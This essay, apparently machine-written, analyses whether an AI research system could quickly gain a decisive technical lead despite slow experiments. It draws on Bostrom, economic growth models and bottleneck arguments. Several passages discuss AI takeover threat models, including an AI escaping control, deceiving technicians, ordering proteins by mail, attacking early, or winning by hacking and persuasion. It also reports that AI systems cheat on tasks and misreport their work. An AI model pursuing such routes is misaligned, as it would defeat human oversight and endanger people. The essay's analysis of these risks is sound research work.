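# Could an AI Research System Gain a Decisive Technical Lead Quickly, Given the Time That Experiments Take?

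## What would a decisive technical lead be, and where do experiments come in?

A decisive technical lead is a technological advantage so large that its holder could overpower everyone else. Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a machine able to do science much faster than people might quickly gain one for itself or for the state or company that runs it. The worry grew out of an idea from the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would soon far surpass human intelligence.

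An AI research system, which may be one AI model or many copies working together, can do the cognitive labour of research at least as well as human experts. This labour includes theory, design, planning, coding and analysis, and software can supply it quickly and in bulk. The rest of research depends on physical processes that take time, such as cells dividing or a new alloy cracking. Many experiments are also serial, meaning that each must wait for the result of an earlier one. A chain of ten three-week experiments takes thirty weeks even if nobody pauses to think in between, and a thousand extra laboratories would not shorten it. How quickly the system could gain a decisive technical lead therefore depends a good deal on how many such chains it must complete to develop a technology that could win a war.

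### Bostrom's definition, and how fast "fast" is

The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), under which a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A decisive technical lead is that same position, reached through technology. The definition concerns what the holder could do. Bostrom treated whether the holder would use the advantage to suppress competitors as a separate question.

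Bostrom tied the chance of such an advantage to the speed of "takeoff", the passage from a machine with roughly the abilities of an ordinary adult to one far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He distinguished three speeds:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments have time to negotiate treaties and train new experts, and several projects would probably go through it side by side.
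- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can respond, but only with the institutions and tools they already have. There might be one project in takeoff or several.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Everything depends on preparations already in place, and the first project almost certainly finishes before another begins.

These labels are not used consistently. One chapter later, Bostrom extends "fast takeoff" to include weeks, and the researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord count even months as fast. Two people who disagree about "fast takeoff" may just have different lengths of time in mind.

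Bostrom thought that a slow takeoff was improbable. He reasoned that the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals the design effort that goes into the system, divided by the difficulty of improving it. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself begins to supply more of that effort than everyone else does. One of his illustrations starts with a system that doubles in capability every 18 months under steady outside effort. Once the system's own effort counts too, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover. This calculation makes the strong assumption that improvement keeps getting easier as the system gets better, and Bostrom offered it only as an illustration. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, rewrote the chapter's argument as ten explicit steps in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) and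 did not think that it held. Grace thought the most controversial step was the claim that a human-level system would either grow explosively before the crossover or already be close to it.

There is a further gap, and it matters more for experiments. Takeoff measures how clever a machine is, which is a different thing from what the machine has managed to build. Take Bostrom's own example of a one-year takeoff, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, in which the leader starts six months ahead. At month 12 the leader is superintelligent and the runner-up is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concluded that the leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable its competitors. But the runner-up arrives at month 18. The conclusion therefore needs about six months to be long enough to turn better thinking into something that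 really does disable a competitor. A cyberattack might fit. A new weapon that needs a long series of tests and then a factory might not. (If the delay is the same for both projects, the leader stays six months ahead. What the delay adds is time for the rival to notice, copy or strike first.)

### The argument in four steps

Most versions of the case for a rapid lead have the same skeleton. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), pieced much of it together from statements by people who hold the view. Combined with Bostrom's account, it comes to this:

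1. AI automates research. AI systems take over most or all of the work of improving AI, and then the thinking part of other sciences.
2. Cognitive labour multiplies. The systems run faster and in more copies, and they help to build better successors. If this feedback greatly accelerates AI progress, the result is an intelligence explosion.
3. New technologies follow. Amadori and colleagues list drone swarms, defences against nuclear missiles, and cyberattacks that could stop an enemy from retaliating.
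4. Rivals cannot catch up in time. The leader's gap widens, and the leader acts before anyone can close it.

Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and one a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the intelligence explosion is rapid (quoted in a longer version of the survey by Amadori and colleagues).

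AI systems have begun to automate research, though almost all of the work they do is on computers. As of December 2026, they write most of the code at the companies that build them. They complete AI research tasks that take a human expert hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take a few seconds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, the share of research and development work that AI finished with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI systems sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But they also cheat on tasks, misreport their own work and fail at some debugging jobs that experienced researchers can finish. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments, supply chains and regulation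 may keep even superhuman AI from speeding up technology very much.

That caveat is about bottlenecks, inputs that stay slow or scarce and so limit the whole however plentiful everything else becomes. Different bottlenecks bear on different parts of the argument. Experiments matter most between the multiplied thinking and the new technologies: a million copies of a brilliant chemist could produce a million hypotheses by lunchtime, and somebody would still have to mix the reagents. AI research needs experiments too, but they run on chips, with no cells or steel involved. Learning by doing, the improvement that comes only from making or using a thing repeatedly, comes in a little later, when a device that worked once on a bench has to work every time. Then come factories, since one working interceptor does not protect a country. (Factories also matter near the start, because somebody has to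 make the chips.)

Social change has more to do with using a technology than with inventing it. A government that wants to rebuild its army around new machines needs officers, suppliers and legislators to cooperate. A leader that needs only one small, secret device can do without most of that cooperation.

Rivals may be able to catch up by copying the leader, and history gives this some support. Bostrom compared six prestige or military technologies of the twentieth century. The gaps between the leader and the nearest follower ranged from about one month, for human spaceflight, to about sixty months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The gap for the atomic bomb was about 49 months. Spies and published information often helped the follower, as did knowing that the technology was possible. But Bostrom doubted that copying gets easier as the leader pulls further ahead,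 because a rival too far behind may lack the machinery needed to use the leader's advances. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) finds that copying is the most serious obstacle even for a country that seeks dominance through economic growth alone.

If correct, these objections would prove different things. Slow experiments could stretch days into years, but the leader could still finish ahead. If competitors could easily copy the leader's work, the lead could disappear even if every experiment finished overnight.

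### How the dispute developed

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". The passage, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, leaves out the building and testing that invention also requires.

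Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued the matter with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, in what is now called the Foom debate. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky reasons that humans have never been able to use what they gained from their discoveries to get bigger or faster brains, while an AI could, so its growth should be far steeper than theirs. Once it had used up the quick improvements, it could email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some with a 72-hour turnaround, and use the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Yudkowsky attributes the opposing view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, any single AI would be small next to an economy of seven billion people, and most progress in AI would come from the world at large. The whole economy might double in a month to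 a year, but no single system would grow far faster than the rest of it.

In his paper, Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in 1942, as a simple picture of feedback, though he disclaims any argument by analogy. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew, doubling every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the slow breakdown of fission products, and without them the figure would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the quick neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. We can also ask of a research programme whether its fast part can sustain growth without its slow part. Slow laboratory work hardly holds progress back if thinking, coding and simulation are enough to keep it compounding, but the laboratory sets the pace if progress needs even a small contribution from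 it to keep compounding.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly was sure that it does. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on the website The Technium, Kelly criticized a scenario much like the mail-order proteins and used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. No amount of thought about existing data will reveal how a cell ages, Kelly wrote, because the necessary experiments take calendar time and nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. Simulations help, but someone has to check them against the real thing, which runs at its own speed. This is a good argument that superintelligence would not transform the world the day after it arrives, but a much weaker argument that it would not do so within five years. Kelly himself expected AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly. His examples also come from slow fields of science, and an AI or a state could overpower its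 rivals without curing old age or building a particle collider.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2017) drew on the psychology of expertise to argue that the feedback through which people become experts does not have to come from new experience. Chess players spend more time predicting the moves in published games than playing live opponents, and an AI could test its predictions against the enormous written and filmed record of human behaviour. Sotala accepted that physics would probably need new experiments, but thought that an AI might find enough power in fields that do not, such as mathematics and software security. The paper concluded that a takeover within days or weeks remained plausible.

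Sotala found no way to set a practical minimum on the time required, but he did not show that the time would be short. His route also avoids the problem of experiments without solving it, because an AI that wins by hacking and persuasion may not need new physical technology at all. Its success would therefore be little evidence of how fast such technology can be developed.

### Two kinds of leader, and a lower bar

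An AI system that leads humanity is in a very different position from a state that leads other states. Amadori and colleagues separate these cases into two schools of thought. In the "dominance" school, whoever builds superintelligence stays in control of it and gains power over everyone else. In the "extinction" school, the AI escapes control. The two schools largely agree on how fast AI will progress but disagree about who ends up in charge.

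For experiments, the main difference is that a state has workers, test ranges and soldiers from the start, while an AI acting on its own begins without a laboratory, a mine or an army. The AI has to hire people, deceive them or take over machines that they built, and every experiment that needs a technician gives someone a chance to notice. Robots could end that dependence, but somebody must first make them. A state's difficulty is opposition from other states, which have their own scientists and spies, and in some cases nuclear weapons. Secrets are also harder for a state to keep. Bostrom pointed out that an AI made of perfectly loyal parts has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

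The distinction between an AI that only gives advice and one that can act is not always clear. Sotala (2018), *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, describes how an AI can gain the power to act without escaping, because a company under competitive pressure puts it in charge. The AI might also officially remain an adviser, but one whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. In either position, an AI can order experiments as easily as a chief executive can.

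Sotala also questioned whether world domination is the right bar, since an AI could destroy civilisation, and itself along with it, without ever dominating the world. Sotala therefore proposed a weaker notion, the "major strategic advantage", meaning one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe is serious worldwide harm and at least ten million deaths. Superhuman skill in one dangerous area, such as biological or cyber warfare, might be enough.

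The lower bar means that an attacker has fewer things to invent, and so a shorter chain of experiments to run. Some of the means already exist. Whoever has authority over a nuclear arsenal, for example, would need only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war. An attacker might also have reason to act before its experiments are finished. If two AI systems are each preparing a takeover, the longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Either might therefore attack early, with untested technology and poor odds, because it expects its odds to get worse.

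## How much faster would research go if thinking cost almost nothing?

Research would speed up sharply at first, and then whatever thinking cannot replace would set the pace. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, noticed something similar about computers in 1967: adding processors to a machine speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name works just as well for a research project:

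S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time spent on thinking, s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes.

A ten-year project with p = 0.7 has seven years of thinking and three years of waiting for experiments, parts and permits. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, the seven years shrink to about eight months and the project takes 3.7 years. If the thinking becomes instant, the project still takes three years. With p = 0.95, instant thinking would cut the project from ten years to six months.

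| Thinking becomes faster by | Whole project, p = 0.7 | Whole project, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 times faster | 6.9 times faster |
| 100 times | 3.3 times faster | 16.8 times faster |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 times faster | 19.6 times faster |
| No limit | 3.3 times faster | 20 times faster |

Past a certain point, faster thinking hardly speeds up research. If thinking takes up 70% of a ten-year project (p = 0.7), increasing its speed from a hundredfold to a millionfold saves less than a month. The overall speed-up then depends mainly on p, which is close to 1 in pure mathematics and much lower in drug development. Research can go ten times faster only where thinking takes up at least nine tenths of the time.

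The formula assumes that the three years of waiting stay fixed, but a better thinker might need fewer experiments. If good design halved the waiting, the first project would take eighteen months, while faster thinking alone could never bring it below three years. The formula therefore limits how quickly the same research could be done, and an AI research system would presumably do different research.

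### A vaccine designed in two days

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, made from messenger RNA (mRNA), took most of a year to develop even though its design took only days. Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the vaccine's sequence. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, the final large trial began on 27 July, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the sequence was settled.

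Those two days were only part of the thinking behind the vaccine, so it would be too pessimistic to set p at about 0.006 and conclude that an infinitely fast designer would have brought the vaccine forward by only two days. Moderna could work so quickly because researchers had already spent years studying other coronaviruses and learning how to get mRNA into cells. Better thinking in 2010 might therefore have saved more time than in January 2020. People also had to think about how to run the trials, make the doses and analyse the data.

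Some of the 340 days would have been very hard to remove. Volunteers took two doses four weeks apart, and then the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus. A larger trial collects infections sooner, so money can shorten the second wait but not the four weeks between doses. Other delays were institutional. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the FDA held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because its rules require at least fifteen days' public notice.

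Even so, 340 days was much faster than the previous record for a new vaccine, which was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Companies and governments beat it by running stages in parallel and paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. With enough motivation, people can shorten the "fixed" part of a project several-fold.

The constraints on gaining a decisive technical lead would be different. A state building a secret weapon could skip regulatory approval, and a hostile AI would ignore side effects, but both would still need to find out whether what they built worked.

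### The idea production function

Amdahl's law deals with one project at a time. For technology as a whole, economists use an "idea production function", which relates the pace of progress to the amount of research effort:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists in practice measure by productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and equipment. The left-hand side is how fast A rises. L is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that makes the units work. The two exponents describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

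The first, λ, accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams working at once will sometimes discover the same thing, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75, which means that a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only about thirty times as fast.

The other exponent, β, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse take β = 2.4 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the period since 1930. With these values, each time technology doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes about nine times as much research effort. This fits history fairly well, since the effective number of researchers rose roughly twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 and progress did not speed up.

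In this model, the number of researchers has to keep growing for technology to improve at a steady rate. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what it would take to fit a hundred years of progress at that ordinary rate into ten. Technology would have to improve ten times as fast. Because of duplication, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Then, because ideas keep getting harder to find at ten times the usual pace, effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over the decade this multiplies to about 620. (If the effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, they put the requirement at about one doubling a year, or roughly a thousandfold.)

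The paper's conservative scenario gives an estimate of how much research effort AI could supply. In it, AI matches the combined research ability of all human researchers only after training runs have stopped growing, and no software feedback loop follows. Better algorithms then increase total effort 10,000-fold over the decade, and more chips for running the systems increase it another 1,000-fold, which makes ten million-fold overall. On the simple model, that would bring more than three hundred years of progress in ten years.

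A few pages later, though, they describe what looks like the same scenario as a "ten billion-fold" increase, a thousand times more than their table shows. The listed ingredients give the table's figure of ten million. Their conclusion still holds, because ten million is far more than a thousand, but the margin for error is much smaller than the later passage suggests.

If research had gone ten times faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. At that pace, a project six months ahead of its rival would have a lead worth about five years of ordinary technological progress. That is as long as the longest gap in Bostrom's comparison of twentieth-century technologies, and none of those gaps let the leader overpower everyone else. A tenfold acceleration might therefore be too little for a decisive lead unless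 the leader started more than six months ahead or the extra five years of progress happened to produce a decisive weapon.

### How much should experiments count?

The calculation so far treats research as pure thought, which MacAskill and Moorhouse accept is wrong. They list hands-on work, serial experiments, human drug trials and laboratory equipment as things that would slow progress. To be cautious, they raise the required growth in thinking from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and that factor of ten is their only allowance for experiments.

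They do not estimate the factor from data on experiments, though a footnote gives a partial justification. There they split research effort into thinking and physical inputs, and combine the two in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

L = C^γP^(1−γ)

C is cognitive labour, P is physical labour and equipment, and γ is the weight on thinking. γ is set at 0.7 because wages make up about 70% of research spending in the United States. To compensate for fixed physical inputs, the initial jump in thinking has to be 3.73 times as large as before, and the growth afterwards 43% faster. Over a decade, this comes to an extra factor of between twelve and sixteen, depending on the compounding method. A factor of ten is therefore about right, though a little low, for this formula and weight.

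Both are open to challenge. Wages pay for pipetting and welding as well as for thinking, so the weight on thinking could well be lower than 0.7. (MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could also take over some of what research budgets now spend on things other than wages.) Lower weights raise the requirement very quickly:

| Weight on thinking (γ) | Growth in thinking needed for a century in a decade |
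|---|---|
| 1 | about 620-fold |
| 0.7 | about 9,800-fold |
| 0.5 | about 380,000-fold |
| 0.4 | about 10 million-fold |
| 0.3 | about 2 billion-fold |

The conservative scenario supplies ten million, which is just about enough for a weight of 0.4. That is a decent safety margin, so the case for a century of progress in a decade would be fairly robust if the weight were the only doubt.

The choice of formula matters much more. In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough extra thinking can always make up for having fewer experiments. With enough researchers, a laboratory with one microscope could match a laboratory with any number of them. The opposite assumption is that thinking and experiments are strict complements, like left and right shoes. Each experiment needs a certain amount of thought, and any thought beyond that is wasted. If experiments were already the scarce input, a ten-million-fold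 increase in thinking would then add nothing.

Most research presumably lies somewhere in between. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0 for strict complements. Suppose σ is one half, and keep the 70% weight on thinking. Infinite thinking with a fixed supply of experiments would then multiply total research effort by only 3.3, which is Amdahl's ceiling for p = 0.7. After allowing for duplicated effort, progress would be about 2.5 times as fast. However much thinking was available, achieving a century of progress in a decade would require the supply of experiments to grow about 186-fold.

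MacAskill and Moorhouse's most general reply is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. That may well be true, but a decisive lead depends on which fields advance. A century of progress in mathematics would not by itself provide a defence against missiles. However, a leader might need a breakthrough in only one field, and it could be a field where research moves fast, such as software security, which Sotala had in mind.

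They also expect better experiments, and more of them. An AI research system could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing the most informative experiments. It could also direct people, and later robots, to run more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops that could help. Advances in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. But laboratories and robots take time to build, so this argument depends on how quickly industry can build them.

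### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) treats research as a set of tasks and cites earlier estimates of how easily one task can replace another in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The tasks were complements to some degree in every field. In the median field σ was about one half, which means that overall output behaves like a harmonic mean, an average that depends mostly on the smallest numbers. Amdahl's law has the same form. However, the estimates come from differences between the people in research teams, and nobody has yet measured the trade-off between superhuman thinking and physical experiments.

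Jones then calculates how much more progress each research dollar would buy, starting from the third of research spending that goes to machines of all kinds, from computers to centrifuges. If these machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress would be at most 4 times as fast, and if it took over nine tenths of them, at most 225 times.

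These ceilings are too high for a project that depends on serial experiments. The 2.25 is the product of two factors of 1.5. The first comes from getting a third of the work for free, and the second comes from spending the money saved on the remaining tasks. But spending more money does not make a three-week test finish in two weeks. With only the first factor, the ceilings fall to 1.5, 2 and 15.

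Jones also calculates that for a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least about half of the tasks that human researchers do, however capable it was. The share would be about 60% if machines became a hundred times more productive, and about 80% if they became only ten times more productive. How many tasks AI can take over therefore matters more than how well it does them. Jones points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match.

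Charles Jones, another economist, makes a related argument about the whole economy under the name "weak links". A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so strengthening the others soon stops helping. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive while the rest stay as they are:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

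Here s is the automated tasks' share of the economy's costs. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. With that value, infinite productivity in cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy would raise output by only 18%.

That is a one-off gain. Jones and Tonetti also let automation speed up research, which then leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past seventy years, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed pace of automation, and the historical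 data are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had become automated in each year, a step they themselves call "heroic".

Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the inputs. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come much earlier than Jones considers, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, observe that many of the arguments against explosive growth work only if σ is small. If AI automates nearly all work, they put the chance of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

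Economic output is a poor guide to military power. If software is 2% of the economy, a perfect hacker might add almost nothing to national income and still be able to switch off a rival's electricity. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the dangers, because damaging a single link can do great harm. Building a fleet of new aircraft requires getting every link right, while a saboteur needs to break only one. The weak-links argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt a lead that depends on complicated new machines, but a much weaker reason to doubt one that depends on sabotage.

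### More researchers than the work can use

Even the thinking part of research may not speed up as much as these models imply. Doubling the workers and machines in a factory can double its output, because the second set can do exactly what the first does, but doubling the researchers on a problem may not double the discoveries, because making the same discovery twice adds nothing. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, builds a model around this problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

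The standard idea production function accounts for duplicated effort through λ. If λ is fixed, every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, so with enough researchers technology could advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots at a factory. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over, and each round has to wait for the one before.

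Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let the engineers test many improvements at once. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps people or AI systems divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them all work at once.

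This leads to three possible outcomes once AI has automated research:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The limit never matters, and the standard models are right.
2. It improves more slowly than the supply of effort but faster than technology in general. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
3. It improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth. Automation may make progress permanently faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

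The model also applies to AI research. Some of the calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish. Buying more chips lets a company run more experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or other new technology can shorten each one. A million AI researchers would also need enough useful work to keep them all busy, and some way of learning from each other's results.

Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything the previous one knew, which could give a large one-time jump. But copies also tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He does not say which of the three outcomes is most likely, because hardly anybody has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. He suggests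 giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when the extra agents stop helping.

In a footnote that credits Trammell with the point, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a rough calculation using a version of their model in which progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or about thirteen times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear, whereas the same increase in effort was enough for three centuries in their main model.

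Trammell's argument matters most for a would-be leader over short periods. In three months, an AI research system would have to rely mostly on the tools it already had, whereas ten years would leave time to build better simulators and reorganise the work.

### What people in the field expect

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the question its best-known name in October 2024 with the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei listed five things that limit those returns:

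- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- the need for data, which intelligence cannot conjure up where nobody has made the measurements
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems, which makes them very hard to predict
- constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical trials and habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei expected AI to overcome many of these limits over time, though never all of them. He forecast that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. This is the same tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse reached, and it is for biology, the field Kevin Kelly used to show that thinking alone does not produce progress. Amodei is very optimistic about AI and imagined millions of geniuses working at ten to a hundred times human speed, yet he still forecast only about a tenfold acceleration.

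The forecast remains untested, because the period it covers begins only when AI of that kind exists. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that such AI could be as little as one or two years away and that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its successors. That would allow the forecast to be tested sooner, but it isn't evidence about how long a cell culture takes.

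AI researchers in general are divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey led by Katja Grace, asked some respondents in 2023 about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. On another question, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty years. These medians had not changed since 2016, although the researchers had come to expect such machines much sooner.

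Only about 300 people answered each of these questions, and they were experts on AI, not on running laboratories or factories. Their answers are also hard to apply here because the questions were about AI that does "nearly all research and development". Such AI must be doing the physical work too, so the respondents were judging a world in which many of the bottlenecks had already gone. Someone could think the argument quite likely to be right and still doubt that thinking alone would speed up technology tenfold.

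Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, so they know more about what these can do, but they also have more reason to believe in them. The sample is small and may lean towards people who already took the idea seriously, since 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part.

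## Can AI research speed itself up without waiting for the physical world?

AI research depends less on the physical world than any other experimental science, because its experiments are computer programs. A researcher with an idea for a better way to train a model writes some code, runs it on chips and reads off a score. A small test can finish within minutes. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies need to automate only the work of their own researchers to set off an intelligence explosion, and that this work requires no robots.

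Chan and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work. Much of this research has clear measures of success, the companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it, and whoever automates it first gains a large advantage over competitors. Extrapolating recent trends, they tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI systems will handle research projects that last months.

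The research workforce could then grow very suddenly. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. They also assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

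Going from thousands of researchers to millions would give AI progress a large one-time boost. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much the new researchers improve their successors and how long each round of improvement takes.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways better AI can produce better AI: by improving the software, designing better chips, or building more chips.

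| Feedback loop | Main delay each time round | Chance that this loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less for adjustments to an existing one | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to produce enough chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
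| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

The authors call these numbers very rough, and the percentages ignore regulation and war. The trillionfold figure for software is little better than a guess. It is based on the assumptions that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses while growing up, and that software could then become ten million times more efficient than the brain.

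The software loop is the quickest but also the least likely to keep accelerating, because researchers have to keep finding new ideas, and those get harder to find. If robots can build robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, even without new ideas. Forethought estimates the chance of continued acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% for all three loops.

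Only the software feedback loop avoids the physical world. Chip design is mostly thinking, but designers have to test their ideas on real chips, and much of their know-how is learned by working under experienced designers at companies that don't build AI. An AI research system could therefore complete the software loop several times before the first redesigned chip arrived.

### When does the software loop speed up?

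Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with an invented example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a half. The doubling after that takes four and a half papers, which four researchers finish in just over a month. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

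Now suppose that each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, so the first three require 2, 6 and 18 papers. These doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

Researchers define the returns to research effort, r, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, which means each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, r is about 1.7, and if each takes three times as much, r is about 0.6.

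The idea production function leads to the same condition. Let A now stand for the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, the amount of research effort is the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it:

L = C·A

Putting this into the function gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, the percentage growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

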